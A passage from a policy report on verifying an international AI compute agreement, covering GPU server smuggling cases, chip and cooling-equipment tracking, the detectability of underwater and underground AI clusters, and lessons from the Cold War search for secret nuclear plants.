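Payments also look promising as a sign in the smuggling cases. The owner of EarthMade Computer, a small Californian company, is charged with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. A bank might ask why shipping companies were buying so many servers. In Houston, Hsu and his company received more than $50 million that came from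 China.

Hardware efficiency also affects payments less than it affects heat or electricity use. In one order, EarthMade's owner allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $280,000 each. At that price, 100 servers would cost $28 million, an unusual sum for a company with no obvious need for them. But if they were similar to DGX H100s, they would draw only about 1 MW, so their electricity bill could resemble a cold store's. A violator could split the payments among shell companies, so investigators would also need to know who owned those companies.

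A more basic weakness of customs data is that a shipment can be legal when it leaves and become illegal only after the next border. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries. At the time, exports to Malaysia and Singapore, the stated destinations, didn't need a licence. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. EconoTimes reports no results from the rule yet. Smugglers may switch to other countries.

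Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals for agreements suggests that illegal trade has received relatively little attention. Six would track chip production, but only two include measures to detect illegal chip trade. The comparison has no category for tracking parts for cooling or rack power.

Chips are a better choice than cooling parts for a tracking system because fewer companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processor chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that leading accelerators use. Many companies in several countries make CDUs and cold plates.

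Tracking each chip from the factory also has no obvious minimum cluster size, because inspectors follow every chip, even one bound for a single server. Koopmanschap and Barten expect theft in transit to become easier, though, when a violation requires fewer chips. As clusters get smaller, cooling records stop being useful much sooner than chip tracking. A cluster of air-cooled servers needs no CDU at any size, and a cluster of a few thousand H100-equivalents in Vera Rubin racks needs only one or two.

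Cooling records could still help inspectors find hardware that already exists when an agreement begins. If a company had bought 20 large CDUs but declared a site that needed only five, inspectors could ask to see the others. Rack makers' delivery, service and warranty records would be more direct evidence. Inspectors would have to search quickly, before an owner could move the equipment or alter the records.

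### What the cases can't tell a treaty inspector

All of these cases were detected, so they can't show what share of smuggling succeeds. In one scheme in Taiwan, 57% of the servers reached China before the authorities stopped it, but undiscovered schemes may have delivered all of theirs. The smugglers who were caught may also have been unusually careless or worked on an unusually large scale.

An international agreement could give inspectors an advantage over export enforcers by opening factories, sales records and data centres in both the exporting and receiving countries. In the smuggling cases, US investigators had little chance of checking the final destination because it was in China. An FBI official alleges that the owner of EarthMade sold hardware to the Chinese government. A treaty would make checks at the destination easier only if the receiving state gave the access it had promised,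 and a state with a secret cluster might not.

Export controls also concern where chips go, whereas an AI agreement would concern how much computing anyone has and how they use it. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes an opening statement in which Senator Tim Scott cites reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Remote use does not require any chips to enter China. Under an AI agreement, the data centres might be fully declared, and inspectors would need to check the work running on them.

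A state with its own chip and cooling industries may not need to import anything. Wasil and colleagues list locally made chips and older chips as ways around customs analysis. In China, Huawei makes accelerators, and domestic suppliers can provide the cold plates, CDUs and power equipment. Foreign customs records might show none of these purchases.

Inspectors would then have to monitor the state's chip factories directly. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. They expect this to change if violations come to require less computing, but think the factories would still be easier to find than the clusters using their chips.

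## Underwater, underground and disguised sites, and the record of hidden nuclear plants

If inspectors lose track of some chips, they have to find where they are installed. A state with a lot to hide might choose the seabed, a mine or an ordinary-looking factory instead of a conventional data centre. Researchers have studied only the seabed in detail. For the other two, the nearest evidence comes from the long search for secret nuclear plants, which became much harder when a new technology made those plants smaller.

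### What sensors could detect on the seabed

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, by Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, considers an underwater cluster with the capacity of 100,000 H100s. Its servers would sit in sealed steel vessels, or pods, that release heat into the sea. A cable from shore would carry power and data. Microsoft ran a pod off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial pods off Hainan.

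Microsoft's underwater pod drew 240 kW, whereas the imagined cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW. The cluster would need 75 to 100 pods of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed, and no independently verified pod has reached 2 MW.

An infrared satellite could detect the cluster only if the heat warmed the surface noticeably. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming as follows:

warming = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × volume of water flowing past each second)

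In a calm lake, 150 MW of heat would warm the water by about 0.7°C if it mixed through a depth of 35 metres. In summer, when only the top 10 metres mix, the warming would be 2.4°C. Off most open coasts, currents would spread the heat so widely that the surface would warm by less than 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. SatVu's sharper images wouldn't solve this, because its camera uses wavelengths poorly suited to measuring the absolute temperature of the sea.

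Newer chips would make the signal even weaker. Vera Rubin racks providing 100,000 H100-equivalents draw about 32 MW, including supporting equipment. Spread over the same area of the same calm lake, that heat would warm the water by about 0.15°C, or 0.5°C in summer.

Sound is slightly more promising. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the mains. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating microphone could pick up the cluster's hum from 5 to 20 km away, though their figure for its loudness could be off by 15 decibels either way. Territorial waters extend 22 km from the coast, so the microphone would probably have to be inside them. The US Navy's network for tracking submarines would be little help, because it relies on a layer of deep water that carries sound over long distances, and existing pods are in shallow water.

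A hum is also hard to trace to its source, because ships, wind farms and pumping stations all hum at the same frequency. An underwater drone with sonar could image the whole cluster of pods in a few passes, but an alert host would probably notice it, so inspectors would need an agreement that allowed such surveys. Teague and colleagues point out that a state that refused them would attract suspicion.

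Satellites can't detect a cluster 30 metres underwater, because radar doesn't penetrate seawater and ordinary cameras can't image that deep. Both can detect ships and shipyards, so construction is a much better time to look. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that an underwater cluster needs. Teague and colleagues assume that a similar number of shipyards could build the cluster's pods. Ships normally broadcast their position, and radar satellites can find one that has switched off its transmitter, even at night or through cloud.

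This kind of monitoring would fail if the owner had laid the cable before the agreement began, or if the work looked like an ordinary commercial project. Inspectors might then have to wait until the cluster needed repairs.

### Repairs are a bigger obstacle than cooling

Cooling is one of the easier parts of an underwater cluster. An early Microsoft pod used only 3% of its power for cooling. Existing submarine cables can also carry far more electricity than the cluster needs. According to Teague and colleagues, the decisive obstacle is hands-on maintenance.

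When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s, the job was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a job on 100,000 H100s would stop about every half hour. Software can often restart a job on other machines, so this rate overstates how often a technician would have to act. But common repairs include unplugging and cleaning an optical connector, which nobody can do inside today's underwater pods without lifting them out of the water.

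Fewer than 1% of the servers in Microsoft's underwater pod off Orkney failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the pod contained dry nitrogen and no people to knock things loose. But the pod had no GPUs, and dry nitrogen doesn't prevent optical links from failing. A state would have to either install a lot of spare equipment, which would be expensive and take a long time, or keep sending ships, which satellites could see.

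Denser racks would ease the problem somewhat, because the NVL72's copper cables replace many of the optical links that would otherwise need attention. But a single fault in a dense rack can still affect the whole rack. Faster chips would also help by reducing the number of accelerators. A Vera Rubin cluster needs about 11,400 instead of 100,000 for the same capacity. If each failed as often as one of Meta's H100s, the job would stop every four and a half hours.

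Density matters more at sea than on land because space inside a pressure vessel is expensive. Microsoft's pod held 12 racks that averaged 20 kW each, so a 150 MW cluster would need 625 such pods. A 12-rack pod would need about 170 kW per rack to reach 2 MW, which is close to the 180 kW of a Vera Rubin rack. At 2 MW per pod, the 32 MW Vera Rubin cluster would need 16 pods, leaving much less for monitors of shipyards and cable ships to notice. The study's case against underwater clusters is therefore somewhat weaker for the newest hardware, although the repair problem remains.

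Teague and colleagues still consider underwater sites less likely than underground or disguised ones, where repairs and deliveries are easier. They accept that a finished site on land may be easier to detect than one on the seabed, but they expect the difficulty of hiding marine construction to outweigh this. Their ranking is plausible, but they didn't analyse land sites in the same detail.

### Underground and disguised sites

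Scher and Thiergart list detecting underground construction among their verification methods, but warn that it may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction.

A site at Hagap in North Korea shows how long the uncertainty can last. US intelligence had known about it since 1996 and suspected at various times that it was a plutonium extraction plant, an explosives test site or an underground reactor. According to a press report quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2014), later information suggested it was an archive for the ruling party.

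Investigators had more success with an alleged secret centrifuge site in Iran. Lewis, a nonproliferation researcher, describes how a team used information largely available online to conclude that the site probably didn't contain a centrifuge plant. But the team already knew which site to examine.

Dense racks could make an underground cluster harder to notice during construction, because the owner would have less rock to remove. With a ceiling 4 metres high, the compute racks for 100,000 H100-equivalents would need a cavern of about 23,000 cubic metres with H100 servers, 2,800 with GB200 racks or 800 with Vera Rubin racks. At 2.6 tonnes per cubic metre, the excavated rock would weigh roughly 59,000, 7,300 or 2,100 tonnes. Rooms for power and cooling would add to all three figures and narrow the gap. An existing mine might need little digging.

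An underground AI cluster still needs power and cooling. Its heat has to reach the surface in air or water, so inspectors could look for vents, outdoor coolers or warm discharges near a suspected entrance. No published study has measured how visible that heat would be.

Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that a state could power a large hidden cluster with its own reactor. The reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply the roughly 130 MW that 100,000 H100s need. The state would then have to hide the reactor as well as the cluster. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) say in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* that satellites can easily recognise even a reactor of about 30 MW if it is above ground, but that building it underground could make detection harder.

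The Soviet record suggests that ordinary-looking buildings hide secrets better than remote strongholds do. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, reports that by 1965 US intelligence had identified every Soviet centre for producing plutonium or enriched uranium, including one inside a mountain at Zheleznogorsk. But the CIA may not have known about the factories and institutes in Moscow, Novosibirsk and other cities that designed or made non-nuclear warhead parts in buildings with no distinctive features.

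People who work at or deliver to a disguised site may be the best source of evidence. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes and chip tracking could work even if a developer split its computing among fairly small clusters. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources as highly feasible and available within a year. Several of the nuclear cases below also depended on information that satellites couldn't have provided.

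### What inspectors could recognise inside

An agreement might let inspectors enter a suspicious building. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks the design of nuclear facilities. Inspectors would compare the data centre with its plans to look for hidden rooms.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq carried out secret nuclear work at some of the sites that IAEA inspectors were visiting, and the inspectors didn't detect it. Laboratory tests of samples from Iraqi sites later helped to disprove Iraq's cover stories.

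No published study has tested how well inspectors can recognise a disguised or recently removed AI cluster. The following points are inferences from the equipment's specifications.

A running cluster would be hard to pass off as something else once inspectors reached the right room. Even if the owner refused to open the racks, inspectors could calculate the heat output from the flow and temperature rise of the cooling water, without learning anything about the owner's software. Ten Vera Rubin racks release about 1.8 MW. If the water warms by 10°C, cooling them takes 43 litres per second, enough to fill a pipe about 16 centimetres wide flowing at 2 metres per second.

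Inspectors could take a second measurement from the electrical supply. The same ten racks draw about 2,500 amps at 415 volts, so inspectors should find thick cables or copper bars and large circuit breakers. A sensor clamped around the cables could measure the current. Either measurement would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the building stored furniture.

Fittings could still help inspectors identify a site after the owner had removed the racks. A room built for NVL72 racks might have a pair of coolant connections about every 60 centimetres, the width of a rack, with a supply of several hundred amps beside each pair. It might also still have its CDUs. Few other rooms would have all of these. Density helps inspectors here, because a room that had held air-cooled servers would look more like any other server room.

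A strong floor would be weaker evidence, because many industrial buildings have one. None of these fittings would prove that the racks had held AI chips. Inspectors can collect traces of uranium from surfaces at a nuclear site, but computing leaves no comparable residue, so an owner who had time to remove the racks and fittings might leave no useful evidence.

Ten Vera Rubin racks and their share of the aisles take up about 13 square metres, so inspectors could easily miss a hidden room of that size in a large data centre. A more reliable check would be to compare the power entering the site with all the loads inside, much as Malaysia's utility does to find stolen electricity. The measurements would have to be accurate, because a hidden cluster drawing 2.9 MW would account for only about 3% of the total in a 100 MW data centre. Inspectors would also need to check that the declared racks weren't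 doing less work than their owner claimed.

Operators could also remove dense racks quickly, since two large lorries can carry a Vera Rubin cluster of that size. Glaser and Niemeyer suggest using satellites to check that no large lorries enter or leave a nuclear site between the request for an inspection and the inspectors' arrival. The same precaution would make sense for suspected AI sites. But they warn that clouds, darkness and the difficulty of redirecting satellites at short notice make continuous observation impractical, so inspectors would have to arrive soon after the request.

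### From giant plants to small ones

Uranium enrichment is the closest precedent for a technology that became more compact. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that reactors and bombs need. Enrichment raises that share, to around 90% for a typical weapon. Gaseous diffusion does this by repeatedly pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. Centrifuges spin the gas very fast to separate the heavier and lighter forms.

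Diffusion plants were enormous. The American plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had 44 acres (18 hectares) under one roof and 12,000 workers at its wartime peak, according to the nuclear policy researcher R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would have fitted in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

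*Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) describes a plant of about that size, with 1,000 centrifuges of a Pakistani design. It would take up about 500 square metres and use 200 kW, and it could produce 25 kg of 90%-enriched uranium a year.

Commercial satellites can detect several signs of the older, larger plants. In *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, Zhang and von Hippel (2000) used declassified spy photographs to show that images with one-metre resolution would reveal vapour plumes from large cooling towers. They also found that Landsat's infrared images could show the warm roofs of diffusion plants. Others had already used Landsat to detect warm water flowing from reactors into lakes and rivers. In a companion report, Zhang and von Hippel concluded that satellites could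 tell whether a large diffusion plant was running if its owner made no significant effort to hide it.

*Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) supports this with two Landsat images of the plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. The roofs were about 11 to 12°C warmer than their surroundings on a cold, windy day in 1991 and 18 to 22°C warmer on a calm day in 1994. Sunlight accounted for some of the difference, but Bernstein calculated that activity inside would raise the roof temperature by at least 5°C even in summer.

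Partial changes were harder to detect. By 1994 the operators had shut down most of the equipment in one of the three main buildings, and its roof appeared to have cooled relative to the others. But the supplier's image processing could also have caused the difference, so Bernstein didn't treat it as proof. Clouds and other problems left only about five usable images a year.

This method is less suited to data centres. Each of the Portsmouth buildings covered more than 11 hectares, and the air beneath the roof was probably around 60°C. A data centre is usually smaller, and its cooling system carries most of the heat to outdoor machines before it can warm the roof.

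Satellites are much less useful for finding centrifuge plants. Bernstein estimates that these plants use about a tenth of the energy and have about a tenth of the roof area of diffusion plants with the same output. Glaser and Niemeyer add that they need no cooling infrastructure, which makes them easier to put underground. The gas inside the equipment is below atmospheric pressure, so any leak draws air in and very little uranium escapes. Habib investigated whether inspectors could instead detect radio waves from the motors. For 1,000 centrifuges, the detection range was 1 to 2 km without shielding and at most 150 metres with 10 mm aluminium casings around the motors.

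Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or restricted materials, and that a secret programme would be extremely difficult to detect. Kemp sees this as a serious gap in controls on nuclear weapons and concludes that governments may have to focus on states' motives for seeking a bomb rather than on their access to technology.

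### What the United States learned from Soviet electricity

The Cold War also provides a test of how much an outsider can learn from a site's power supply. In 1958, the CIA analyst Charles Reeves began studying a magazine photograph of the control room for the Urals electricity grid. Censors had covered the names and meters on the wall display. Lowenhaupt explains in *The Decryption of a Picture* that Reeves identified the power stations and cables on the display by comparing it with about 100 Soviet publications, reports from former prisoners of war and photographs taken from balloons.

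By April 1959, Reeves had estimated that the diffusion plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk received 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and analysts concluded that the estimate was only about 10% too high. The result was impressive, but it took eight months, and Reeves already knew roughly where the plant was.

According to Bukharin, the United States had reasonably accurate figures for the power supply of Soviet diffusion plants in 1965 but didn't know how efficiently the plants used it. It therefore didn't have a good estimate of their uranium production. The same problem affects a proposal by Wasil and colleagues to estimate a data centre's computing from its energy use, because computing per kilowatt varies too much from one generation of chips to the next.

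The United States also missed the Soviet move to centrifuges. A pilot plant started in 1957, and a full industrial plant was complete by 1964. In a July 1964 estimate, US intelligence judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the Soviet Union had so many diffusion plants. The centrifuges were at Novouralsk, the site the CIA called Verkh-Neyvinsk, whose power supply Reeves had worked out.

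American officials must have known about the technology. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had developed centrifuges in the Soviet Union as a prisoner, left in 1956 and later repeated the work at the University of Virginia, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. Yet the efficient new plant remained hidden beside an inefficient old one. The AI equivalent would be an undeclared cluster of new chips inside a known data centre that supposedly contained older ones.

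In 1945, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific leader of the Soviet nuclear project, warned that steam from cooling towers would give away the country's first plutonium plant. He urged the government to build it beside a lake so that it wouldn't need towers, and the government did. This removed one sign of the plant, but US intelligence still identified it.

### How Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar came to light

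An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed Iran's centrifuge plant at Natanz in 2002. Habib uses the case to argue that analysts need other information to know roughly where to look in satellite images. Once they have a location, the images can be very informative. Glaser and Niemeyer note that analysts can go back through archives to reconstruct a site's history.

Iran built a second, smaller centrifuge plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. In September 2009 it told the IAEA that it was building a new enrichment plant. A few days later, the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced the location and said their intelligence agencies had been following the project. They didn't publish everything that had led the agencies there, so we can't tell from this case whether satellites alone would have been enough to find the plant.

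Syria's Al Kibar site apparently held a reactor for making plutonium. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in September 2007, before it began operating. The following April, US officials released satellite images and photographs taken inside the building, so someone had also obtained information on the ground. Glaser and Niemeyer present Al Kibar as an example of a reactor discovered during construction despite efforts to hide its purpose.

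North Korea revealed one of its own plants in November 2010, when it showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a new centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, its best-known nuclear site. Arms Control Wonk reports that North Korea built the plant so quickly that most specialists assumed it wasn't the country's first. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) describes North Korea's plutonium reactors as easy to monitor by satellite, but says the country's enrichment work has fewer distinctive features and fewer visible signs of activity.

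These cases suggest that an AI agreement shouldn't rely on satellites for the initial discovery of hidden sites. Like the smuggling cases, these can't show how often concealment succeeds.

### Are dense racks like centrifuges?

Denser racks, like centrifuges, fit the same output into a much smaller space. But centrifuges also greatly reduce power use, which denser racks on their own don't do. The table compares Bernstein's figures for enrichment with the earlier calculations for 10,000 H100-equivalents.

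| Change | Reduction in power | Reduction in area |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion plant to centrifuge plant | about 10-fold | about 10-fold (roof) |
| The same H100 servers, from one per rack to four | none | 4-fold (racks and aisles) |
| H100 to GB200 | 1.7- to 1.9-fold | 8-fold (racks and aisles), just over 2-fold (building) |
| H100 to Vera Rubin | about 4.4-fold | 28-fold (racks and aisles), perhaps 6-fold (building) |

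Like the earlier estimate for GB200, the figure for a Vera Rubin building assumes that the rooms for electrical equipment, cooling and staff shrink in line with power.

The tenfold fall in energy use is approximate. By Habib's figures, a diffusion plant would need about 1.4 MW to match the 200 kW centrifuge plant, a sevenfold difference, while the most efficient modern centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the energy of diffusion. Whichever figure is used, centrifuges need far less energy for the same output, whereas packing racks more tightly doesn't cut the energy needed for the same computation. If AI hardware has an equivalent of the centrifuge, it is therefore the more efficient chip.

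Absolute power matters more to a searcher than these ratios. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents of Vera Rubin hardware needs 4 to 4.6 MW in total, more than 20 times as much as Habib's centrifuge plant. It also needs cooling equipment for all that power, whereas the centrifuge plant needs almost none. A cluster this size is therefore much less like a hidden centrifuge plant than its small floor area suggests.

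The comparison works better for small clusters. One Vera Rubin rack draws about as much power as Habib's plant and exceeds every limit proposed for monitoring or licensing. Inspectors would find clusters at those limits about as hard to detect as centrifuges.

Larger clusters could become similarly hard to find if chips keep getting more efficient. The Vera Rubin racks for a cluster at Miotti and colleagues' prohibition limit, about 5,000 H100-equivalents, draw 1.4 MW. If performance per watt kept improving by a factor of 1.6 a year, the same computing capacity would need only 200 kW in a little over four years. A cluster at Aguirre's higher limit would take about nine years to get down to 200 kW. These estimates are rough because progress could speed up or slow down, but they suggest that a limit based on computing capacity would get harder to enforce each year even if racks stopped getting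 denser.

The comparison favours AI inspectors most on supply. Kemp's argument depends on many countries being able to make simple centrifuges themselves, but AI chips come from a few factories. Inspectors can watch those factories as well as search for clusters. Glaser and Niemeyer suggest a similar approach for nuclear inspections. They propose looking for the plants that make uranium gas for centrifuges, because those plants release an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much uranium into the air as the centrifuge plants do.

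Even that might not be enough, since filters could remove most of the uranium. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) found that nobody had deployed a robust system for detecting secret nuclear work from its traces in the environment. It attributed this to high costs, limited detectors and simple countermeasures, and predicted that long-term verification would need other methods. Tracking chips to find hidden AI clusters wouldn't depend on such faint traces.
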